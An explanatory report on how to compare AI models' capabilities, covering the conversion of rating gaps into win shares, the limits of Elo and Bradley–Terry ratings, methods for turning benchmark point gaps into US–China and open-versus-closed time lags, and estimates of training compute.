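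CAISI's "IRT-Estimated Elo" score for GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher than its score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under CAISI's statistical model, this means that GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve 93% of the tasks that exactly one of the two solves. It doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would beat DeepSeek V4 Pro 93% of the time, as the name "Elo" may suggest, because the statistical model has no contests between AI models. Each attempts tasks alone, and on many tasks both succeed or both fail.

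Take a task of difficulty δ and two models with capabilities θA and θB. If their successes are independent, the chances that only one of them solves the task are

only A: σ(θA − δ) × (1 − σ(θB − δ))

only B: σ(θB − δ) × (1 − σ(θA − δ))

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds that A is the one that solves it. Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = e^x, the result is

e^(θA − δ) / e^(θB − δ) = e^(θA − θB)

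The difficulty cancels out, so among the tasks that exactly one of the two models solves, A's expected share is σ(θA − θB).

A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 12.5 on the scale in CAISI's May report and by 14 on the one in its July report. The share is 93% either way. Allowing for the sampling error of both scores, it is between about 91% and 94%. The table shows the calculation for three difficulties, using the factor of 12.5:

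| DeepSeek solves | GPT-5.5 solves | Only GPT-5.5 solves | Only DeepSeek solves | GPT-5.5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 93% |
| 50% | 92.6% | 46.3% | 3.7% | 93% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% | 93% |

Because the share is the same in every row, it is also the same for any mixture of these tasks. Psychometricians call this property specific objectivity, meaning that the comparison between two test takers does not depend on which questions they answered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* lists it as one reason the one-parameter model, or Rasch model, has a special status.

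The derivation assumes that the two models fail independently once difficulty is accounted for. In practice, models share some of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

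Extra shared failures raise the stronger model's share, because they remove equal numbers of tasks from the two "only" columns. In the middle row, removing 2 percentage points from each column would leave 44.3% and 1.7%, a share of 96%. Different specialisms lower the share, because each model then solves some tasks that the other cannot.

CAISI's published totals are not enough to check the 93%; that requires the results for each task. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 missed 4% of the questions and DeepSeek missed 10%. If DeepSeek missed everything that GPT-5.5 missed, GPT-5.5's share of the questions that only one model solved is 100%. If they missed entirely different questions, it is 10 out of 14, or 71%. On PUMaC 2024, the two models had the same score to the nearest point, so each must have solved about the same number of problems that the other missed. That puts the share close to 50%, which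 the single rating cannot reproduce.

### Odds on whole benchmarks

Another way to compare the two models is to calculate the odds of success from each benchmark's total score. GPT-5.5's odds divided by DeepSeek's are the odds ratio, which converts back into points on CAISI's scale:

| Benchmark | Odds ratio | Equivalent points |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 5.2 | 300 |
| PortBench | 4.5 | 274 |
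| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 4.4 | 270 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 2.7 | 179 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1.5 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 1.3 | 51 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 1.0 | 0 |

The other two mathematics tests are missing because GPT-5.5 scored 99% and 100% on them, which is too close to the maximum for a stable ratio. PortBench awards partial credit, so its odds are approximate.

All of these ratios are well below 12.5, partly because mixing easy and hard tasks shrinks an odds ratio. The more the difficulties vary, the more it shrinks. If difficulties follow a bell curve, getting from 12.5 down to PortBench's 4.5 would require a model's odds of success to fall by a factor of eight to ten between an average task and one that is one standard deviation harder. That much variation is plausible for a benchmark with both small and large programs.

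The same explanation fails for SWE-Bench Verified. It could account for the reduction from 12.5 to 1.5 only if a task one standard deviation harder cut the odds by a factor of more than ten thousand. Almost every problem would then be either trivial or hopeless for both models. DeepSeek is probably better at this benchmark than its overall rating implies.

GPQA-Diamond is in between, and a few bad questions could account for much of its low ratio. Suppose 3% of the questions had wrong answer keys that neither model matched. Of every 100 questions, 97 would be valid, and GPT-5.5 would have solved 96 of those and DeepSeek 90. The odds ratio would then be 7.5 instead of 2.7, which is a reason to be careful with odds when scores are near 100%.

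### Cycles and non-additive results

A rating for each competitor can predict win rates only if the results have a certain structure. Results are transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Elo ratings need a stronger condition, additivity, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, state exactly. For every three competitors, the log-odds around the circle must sum to zero:

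log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A) = 0

Rock, paper and scissors break the rule completely. All three would receive the same rating, so the formula would give paper a 50% chance of beating rock, although paper always wins.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a real example among eight Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted that the second version would beat the first in 59% of games, but it won only 30%. The ratings also wrongly made the first version the favourite against Zen.

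Ratings can fail even without a cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo*. Suppose voters compare three models, X, Y and Z, with 100 votes for each pair. X beats both Y and Z by 55 to 45, and Y beats Z by 90 to 10. Y has 135 wins in total and X has 110, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts Y 63 points above X. It predicts that Y will win 59% of their contests, though Y won only 45%.

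Near-copies make this worse. If Z's developer releases an identical model under another name and it gets the same results, Y's lead over X grows from 63 points to 119 with no new votes between X and Y. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) both warn about this effect. It matters for any ranking on which companies list several versions of the same model, but only to the extent that the results are not additive.

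#### How far votes on AI models depart from additivity

The departure seems to be real but small. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzed the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues had used. Excluding ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part, which no set of ratings can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. When votes were simulated to follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, sampling noise alone produced a cyclic part of 2.5% on average, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than 1 in 100 simulations.

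After removing the effect of noise, Xing estimated that ratings lose 0.0013 bits of information per vote. For two closely matched models, this corresponds to a typical error of about 2 percentage points in the predicted win rate, or 15 rating points. An error of that size would not change the reading of a 200-point lead, but it is more than a third of the 39-point US lead. The votes are also old, from when versions of GPT-4 ranked highest, and current models may differ more in their specialities.

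Xing's theory is that voters pay more attention to some differences than others, but the data do not establish this as the cause. Pooling voters with different tastes can produce cycles even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three equally sized groups rank three models from best to worst. Programmers rank them A, B, C, writers rank them B, C, A, and students rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a mixture of orderings may similarly explain apparently inconsistent choices by a single language model.

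Despite such problems, a ranking can be right about which model is first even if it is wrong about the distances between models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models from another set of Arena votes and found that their results did not fit a consistent overall order, but that GPT-4 still beat each of the others head to head.

#### AI judges

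Intransitivity also affects rankings in which a language model picks the better answer. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) gave judges three models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. The rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was 21% to 23%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared newer judges on long answers to questions and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, so newer judges are evidently not always more consistent.

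Most of these inconsistencies cancel out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments for 20 models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, they found no cycles between models. The win rates were still not additive, so ranking models by their win rate against one fixed opponent gave results that depended on the opponent. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

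### Ties

The "share of wins" in the conversion table includes half of the ties if the leaderboard counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If 30% of votes were ties, a model with a 39-point lead would win 40.6% of all votes and lose 29.4%. It would win 58% of the votes that weren't ties.

Other statistical models give ties their own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, in which ties become more likely as two ratings get closer. Ties follow this pattern in most sports, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) found little sign of it in 106,000 Arena battles. Even among the tenth of battles with the largest rating differences, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely than usual.

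The prompt had more effect on whether a battle ended in a tie. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective. Two models of very different ability may both answer a simple factual question correctly. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later battles by about 1% to 3%, even though the predictions had to include ties. This suggests that counting a tie as evidence of equal ability makes gaps look too small.

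### Pairs that nobody has compared

Additivity also lets ratings predict the result between two models that have never been compared directly. Bertrand and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the results in various games. In an artificial game that was perfectly additive, Elo's errors were negligible. The typical error rose to 10 percentage points when they made the game one-quarter cyclic, and to 19 when they made it half cyclic.

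The safest way to check a rating difference between two countries' best models is against the votes that compared them directly. A thousand such votes would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. If the ratings imply a 56% win rate and the direct votes show 48%, the ratings are wrong about this pair, however narrow their confidence intervals.

Even accurate ratings are a weak guide to any single vote. Tang and colleagues went through battles in chronological order and predicted each winner from the ratings at that point. Excluding ties, the Bradley–Terry ratings picked the winner 61% of the time for text, 65% for search and 70% for images. When most pairs are closely matched, ratings that correctly predict the long-run share of wins can still mispredict almost half of the individual votes.

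### Repeated contests

A small advantage can add up over many contests. With a 55.6% chance of winning each one, the leader wins a majority of 10 independent contests 52% of the time, since a five–five draw is common. It wins a majority of 100 about 85% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 almost always.

Real contests are rarely independent. If two companies use rival models for 100 software projects in the same programming language, a model's weakness in that language affects all 100. If the results have a correlation of 0.05, the correction for related tasks divides 100 by 1 + 99 × 0.05, so the projects provide only as much information as 17 independent ones. The leader's chance of winning a majority falls from 85% to about 66%. Adding more projects of the same kind would never raise that chance above about 69%.

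Using several models does not make their errors independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A country with three leading models therefore has far fewer than three independent chances to get a hard question right.

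### Success rates, time, power and the future

A win rate doesn't measure how well either model performs in absolute terms. GPT-5.5's 93% share is the same whether it solves 11% of the tasks and DeepSeek solves 1%, or they solve 99% and 90%. In the first case neither model is reliable enough to work unsupervised, and in the second both may be. On Arena, a model can win a vote with a bad answer if the other model's answer is worse.

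Converting a win rate into months requires knowing how fast ratings rise. A 39-point lead equals about two months if the leader gains 20 points a month and almost eight if it gains 5.

Economic and military conclusions need still more evidence. Reporting on the AI Index, Business Today described the old US lead as a "strategic buffer" that had effectively closed. That statement rests on a 39-point gap in ratings based on which answers users of a public website prefer. The ratings include no test of cyberattacks, where CAISI measured one of the largest US leads, and do not reflect how many copies of a model a country can run. The value of an advantage also depends on the kind of competition. A slightly better model may be worth little to a business whose customers would accept either answer, but a great deal to a trading firm that must act before its rivals.

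The probability of winning a vote is different from the probability of being the better model. With intervals of ±5 points on each rating, the 39-point US lead in March 2026 would be about eleven standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore almost certainly ahead of Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview in voters' preferences, although its expected share of votes between the two was only 56%. The chance that an American model will still be first a year later is different from both numbers, because it depends on how quickly each country's models improve and when developers release them.

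## Converting a gap into months

To convert a points gap into a time lag, an evaluator needs a dated record of the leader's past scores. Evaluators use three procedures. In matching, they find the date when the leader was last at the follower's current level. In trend-line fitting, they draw a straight line through each side's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. In threshold timing, they measure how long after the leader the follower passes a fixed score. The three procedures can give lags that differ by several months, even with the same scores.

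### Matching scores day by day

Epoch AI uses matching to compare the United States and China. For each day, it takes the highest ECI score of any Chinese model released by then and finds the last day on which the best US model scored no more than one point higher. The lag is the time between the two days. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14.

The 14-month maximum came in May 2024, just before DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 and GPT-4 scored 125.8, so DeepSeek-V2 caught up only because of the one-point tolerance. Without the tolerance, the lag would have kept growing until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, reaching 18 months.

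The size of the tolerance mattered again at the end of 2025. The best Chinese model was then Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.28 points:

| Tolerance | First US model above the limit | Its release date | Lag on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 point | o3 (146.76) | 16 April 2025 | 8.5 months |
| 1.5, 2 or 3 points | o3-pro (148.75) | 10 June 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 4 points | GPT-5 (150.00) | 7 August 2025 | 4.8 months |

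OpenAI's o3 was 1.48 points above Qwen3-Max, so raising the tolerance from 1 point to 1.5 shortens the lag by almost two months. Raising it further to 3 does not change the lag. An analyst could also easily miss a model such as o3-pro, take xAI's Grok 4 (147.42, released on 9 July) as the next US model above the limit, and calculate a lag of 5.7 months instead of 6.7.

Refitting the index has a similar effect. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 is DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.47. The one-point rule then gives a lag of 6.7 months instead of 8.5. Even that result is fragile, because o3-pro is only 0.04 points above the limit. If it were just below, the lag would be 4.8 months.

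### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 ECI points, and the average lag was 4 months. But the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate, an 8-point rise takes 8/14 of a year, or almost 7 months.

Most of the difference between the 4-month and 7-month estimates comes from a looser test for catching up. For the 4-month estimate, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to 6 months. The remaining one-month difference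 could come from rounding.

A useful approximation for matching is

lag = (points gap − tolerance) / leader's speed

The formula can be checked against the September scores, in which the US lead over China averaged 8.6 points from January to July 2026. With a tolerance of 1 point and a speed of 14 points a year, the formula converts that lead to 6.5 months, while matching day by day gives 6.1 months. By the same formula, the 5% rule works like a fixed tolerance of two to three points.

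Under the 5% rule, a model counts as having caught up more easily when the scores are less certain. If a developer's new model had results on only a few benchmarks, its score would be less certain and the measured lag would probably be shorter, even if the model were no better. Failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equal, so the 4-month figure is best read as a low estimate and the 6-month figure as the central one.

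Epoch AI's earlier comparison of open-weight and closed models, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of 7 points and a lag of 3 months. This lag is less than half the 7 months between China and the United States over nearly the same period, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One difference is that the open-weight group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama. The two comparisons may also have used different matching rules, which would need to be checked before comparing the lags.

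### Fitting trend lines

CAISI uses least squares to fit a straight line to each country's record-setting models, starting from the release of o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. The lag on a given date is how much earlier the leader's line reached the height that the follower's line has on that date.

With the September ECI scores, the procedure uses 12 US models and 13 Chinese ones. The US line rises by 13.9 points a year and the Chinese line by 12.0. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese line was at 155.2, which the US line had reached in mid-December 2025, so the lag was 7.4 months.

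Matching with a one-point tolerance gives a gap of only 4.9 months for the same day. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, and its score of 157.3 was 2.6 points above the Chinese trend line. Matching uses that score unadjusted, while the trend line treats much of the 2.6-point excess as temporary. If Kimi K3 marks a lasting improvement, the trend line will take several more releases to reflect it. If the score is partly luck, matching overstates how far China has caught up.

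The lag also depends on the starting point. DeepSeek-V3 came out nine days after o1 and was not a reasoning model. Without it, the Chinese line rises by only 10.7 points a year and the lag is 7.9 months.

CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each line. At date t, the band extends either way by

W × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of models, tᵢ are their release dates, t̄ is the average date, and s is the typical distance of the scores from the line. The factor W is √(2F), where F is the 95% point of the F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 13 models W is 2.82, compared with 2.20 for an ordinary confidence interval at a single date, because the band has to contain the whole line at once. A straight line that leaves the band anywhere is inconsistent with the data at the 95% level.

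The band is narrowest at the average date and widest at the ends, so it is wide for the latest lag, which is the one most people want to know. For China on 31 July 2026, it extends about 2.4 points either way, or about two months on the US line. The true uncertainty is probably larger. Regression assumes independent errors, but this calculation includes only models that beat all their predecessors, which favours models with lucky scores.

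### Timing how long each threshold takes

The third procedure starts a clock when one of the leader's models first reaches a chosen score and stops it when one of the follower's models does. These are the times for the United States and China, again from the September ECI scores:

| ECI score | First US model | First Chinese model | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
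| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 update, May 2025 | 5.3 |
| 145 | o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | none by early August 2026 | more than 3 |

This method also works on a single benchmark, with a threshold at every 5%, for example, so it doesn't require a combined index. However, it needs results for nearly every important model. If the benchmark's operator never tested the first open-weight model that could have passed 50%, the measured lag lasts until a later model passes, which makes it too long. An analyst has to judge which thresholds are affected and discard them.

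The measured lag also depends on where the threshold is set. At 145 points it was 6.7 months, but at 144 it was 3.8, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 model both scored between 144 and 145. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp missed the 145 threshold by a hundredth of a point. Using many thresholds reduces this problem, although several may compare the same pair of models.

A strong release can pass several thresholds at once. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to reach 154, 155, 156 and 157 points. US models had passed the first two thresholds 7.1 months earlier, the third 5.3 months earlier and the fourth 4.4 months earlier. Matching uses only the highest threshold and gives a lag of 4.4 months, which is how far behind China was when Kimi K3 was released. Averaging over all four gives 6.0 months, which is how long the gaps Kimi K3 closed had lasted on average.

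*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures lags on the Artificial Analysis index, using each record-setting open-weight model's own score as the threshold. The lags range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus on that index. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 scored about six and a half points above Claude 3 Opus, and its lag was about three and a half months. The choice of index can therefore change a lag as much as the choice of procedure.

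### Gaps that are still open

Each closed threshold has two dates, the date the leader reached it and the date the follower did. A forward-looking analysis assigns the 6.7-month gap at 145 points to the leader's date, April 2025, and a backward-looking analysis assigns it to the follower's, November 2025.

The most recent forward-looking lags are incomplete, a problem statisticians call censoring. US models first reached the 13 whole-number scores from 143 to 155 during 2025, and Chinese models reached them an average of 6.4 months later. US models reached the seven scores from 156 to 162 in the first half of 2026, but by early August Chinese models had reached only two of them, after 5.3 and 4.4 months.

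Those two gaps average 4.8 months, but this is weak evidence that China is catching up faster, because only gaps that closed quickly could have closed by August. The other five were still open, one of them already for 4.9 months, and each will raise the average if it lasts long enough.

Backward-looking lags avoid this bias because each gap enters the data when it closes. The alternative is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It counts an open, or censored, gap as lasting at least as long as it has so far. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives a median of 6.0 months across all 20 thresholds from 143 to 162. The median of the 15 closed gaps alone is the same, so censoring is a serious problem here only for an analysis of 2026 by itself.

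### The sawtooth between releases

A lag measured by matching grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it may fall by months. Here is the US–China lag in 2026, with the September scores and a one-point tolerance:

| New best Chinese model | Lag the day before | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, 31 March | 7.7 months | 4.4 months |
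| Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May | 5.9 months | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3, 16 July | 7.1 months | 4.4 months |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 also set Chinese records in April but did not shorten the lag. A measurement on 30 March would have shown a lag of almost eight months, and one taken the next day would have shown just over four. Both would have been correct for that day, but neither describes the spring of 2026 well.

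Lags measured on release days are always at the bottom of the sawtooth, because the lag grows between releases. The lag averaged 4.9 months on the days when the six record-setting Chinese models of January to July came out, and 6.1 months over all days in that period. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures lags only on release days, as does anyone who subtracts the release date of a comparable US model from that of a new Chinese one. Epoch AI averages over all days, so its figure will be higher even with identical scores and tolerances.

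Daily measurements can also make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. The lags for the 212 days from January to July depend on only seven Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which was already out when the year began. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that only 23 of the 324 open-weight models it tracked set a new open-weight record. One delayed release can change an average based on so few models, and an error estimate that treats each day as independent will be far too small.

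### Lucky first crossings

The first model to pass a threshold is often one whose score is too high by chance, so crossing dates tend to be too early for both sides. The biases cancel out if they are equal, but the side with more models near the threshold has the larger bias.

Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the leader has five models at about the same level and the follower has two, their largest upward errors will average about 1.7 and 0.8 points. The difference of 0.9 points lengthens the measured lag by about three weeks if the frontier rises 14 points a year. This effect is small compared with that of the tolerance, but it could be several months on a noisy benchmark with a slowly rising frontier. Requiring two models to pass the threshold, or retesting the first one that does, reduces the bias.

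### Turning score uncertainty into an interval in months

When progress is roughly steady, the lag is the points gap G divided by the leader's speed v. If the errors in the two are independent and not too large, the relative errors combine as

(error of lag / lag)² ≈ (error of G / G)² + (error of v / v)²

Epoch AI estimates the gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Its 90% interval for the speed of the frontier since 2024 is 13 to 18 points a year. The standard errors are about 15% for the gap and 11% for the speed, which combine to about 19%. The central estimate of 6.9 months therefore has a 90% interval of roughly five to nine months, which is too wide to distinguish a lag of six months from one of eight.

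Matching needs a different calculation because the frontier rises in steps. The safest approach is to simulate the whole procedure:

1. Draw one plausible score for every model from the fitted index, keeping scores from the same draw together.
2. Work out both sides' frontiers again from those scores.
3. Find the lag with the chosen tolerance.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the lags.

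The scores being compared need to come from the same draw because some errors are shared. If a benchmark is harder in one draw, all the models that did well on it get higher scores in that draw. Much of that change cancels out in the difference between two models, so drawing each score separately would usually make the interval too wide.

The resulting intervals are often lopsided. DeepSeek-V3.2's score of 146.47 has a 90% interval from 144.77 to 147.68. If China's best score at the end of 2025 could be anywhere in that range and the US scores were exact, then with a one-point tolerance the lag could only be 8.5 months at the bottom of the range, 6.7 in the middle or 4.8 at the top. An uncertainty of less than two points either way in the score therefore produces an uncertainty of about two months either way in the lag.

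The points gap is simpler to estimate than the lag because release dates are known exactly, so all its uncertainty comes from the scores. Publishing both, along with the speed used for the conversion, lets readers redo the calculation with another speed.

### When months are misleading

The leader's rate of progress can change. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 around April 2024. The evidence for a speed-up is good, since two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the test. The size and date of the speed-up are less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate and March 2023 to August 2024.

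This change accounts for much of the fall in the US–China lag. On 6 May 2024, the best US model was 10.6 ECI points ahead of the best Chinese model, and the lag was almost 14 months. On 18 May 2026, the US lead was nearly the same, at 10.7 points, but the lag was just under 6 months.

Lags are least reliable when the frontier is nearly flat. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best US score rose by only 1.4 points. A follower can then be a year behind with a model that is almost as good. Small measurement errors also cause large differences in the lag. For DeepSeek-V2, 0.2 ECI points made the difference between a maximum lag of 14 months and one of 18.

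A follower may also reach a result by an easier route than the leader took. It knows that the result is possible, and it can use methods published since the leader got there and sometimes train on the leader's outputs. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4 about 14 months later with about a twentieth of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The 14 months are therefore a poor estimate of how long DeepSeek would have needed to reach that level first. If US companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies might match the existing ones quickly and then take much longer to go beyond them.

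## Using computing power and training loss as indicators

DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training computation, so comparing training computation would have suggested a much larger gap than test scores did. Analysts still compare computing power because they can estimate it without testing any models, and because it limits what a developer can train and run in future. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures for training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

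### From chips to capability

The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Getting from a count of chips to a model's capability takes several steps:

| Quantity | What an analyst needs to know | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a developer can use | Purchases and rentals | Undisclosed, rented or smuggled chips |
| Chips in one training run | How many chips do other work | Companies rarely publish this |
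| Training computation | Running time and utilisation, the share of the chips' top speed achieved | Interruptions and slow connections between chips |
| Effective compute | How efficient the algorithms are | Efficiency differs between developers and with the size of the run |
| Capability | Data, later training and test results | Models with equal effective compute can have different skills |

To combine errors that multiply together, an analyst adds the squares of their logarithms. Suppose the analyst could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 about the number of chips, 2 about the share of them used in one run, 1.3 about time and utilisation, and 3 about algorithms. The combined factor is 3.9, so if the estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, the true value could be between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁶. If the errors for two developers are independent, the estimated ratio between their effective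 compute could be wrong by a factor of 6.8.

The second step is particularly hard for outsiders because companies also use their chips for experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how companies allocate computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track.

### Estimating training computation

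If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Using all 235 billion parameters would make the estimate more than ten times too high.

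The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Every attempt uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, even if the developer discards it. Developers seldom disclose how many attempts the model made.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × top speed × time × utilisation

For example, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An analyst who assumed 30% utilisation would get 2.3 × 10²⁶.

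Epoch AI grades its estimates of training computation for DeepSeek's models mostly as "confident" and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as "speculative". It has no estimate for Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. Comparisons of US and Chinese training computation therefore have good data mainly for the Chinese models.

Developers occasionally release information that can partly check outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but it would also be consistent with an estimate twice as high.

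### Shares of the world's chips

Analysts estimate a country's or company's share of AI computing power by adding up chip sales or working backwards from the electricity supply of data centres. They weight each chip by its speed, since a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Sales records miss smuggled chips and may leave out chips made in China. Electricity supply can reveal a large site that nobody has announced, but not which chips are inside or who is renting them.

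These omissions can change the result a lot. In an invented example, sales records show US companies with 80 units of computing power, Chinese companies with 10 and everyone else with 10. Chinese companies also rent 4 of everyone else's units, have smuggled in another 2 that the records assign to other countries, and use 6 units of Chinese-made chips that the records leave out. Chinese companies therefore use 22 of 106 units, or 21% instead of 10%, and the US advantage is less than 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

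Smuggling is hard to establish in individual cases. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. Counting legal sales to China would miss such chips, and counting chips in China would miss any that Moonshot used abroad.

### Effective compute

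Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs only a third of the computation for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one.

Epoch AI estimates this efficiency by using its capability scores and data on training computation to calculate how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. The part attributed to software can also include other changes, such as better data or more tuning to the benchmarks.

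A single efficiency factor may not suit both a leader and a follower. An earlier estimate put the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested key innovations from that period on small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that Gundlach and colleagues estimated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to be 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. They extrapolated to 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017.

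If that is right, a developer with more chips also gets more out of each idea. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If two developers used this method at those two scales, the gap in their effective compute would be 3.6 times as large as the gap in FLOP.

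The small-model experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are weak evidence about how efficient current Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot are. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate about algorithmic progress, lists more than a dozen techniques in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that these experiments did not test. Several of them reduce the computation or memory needed per token.

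### Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 130 times as much as the 3.8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. On the cluster of 100,000 chips described above, training Grok 4 would take 145 days and training the DeepSeek model would take 26 hours. Yet Grok 4 scored only about 3 points higher on the ECI, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

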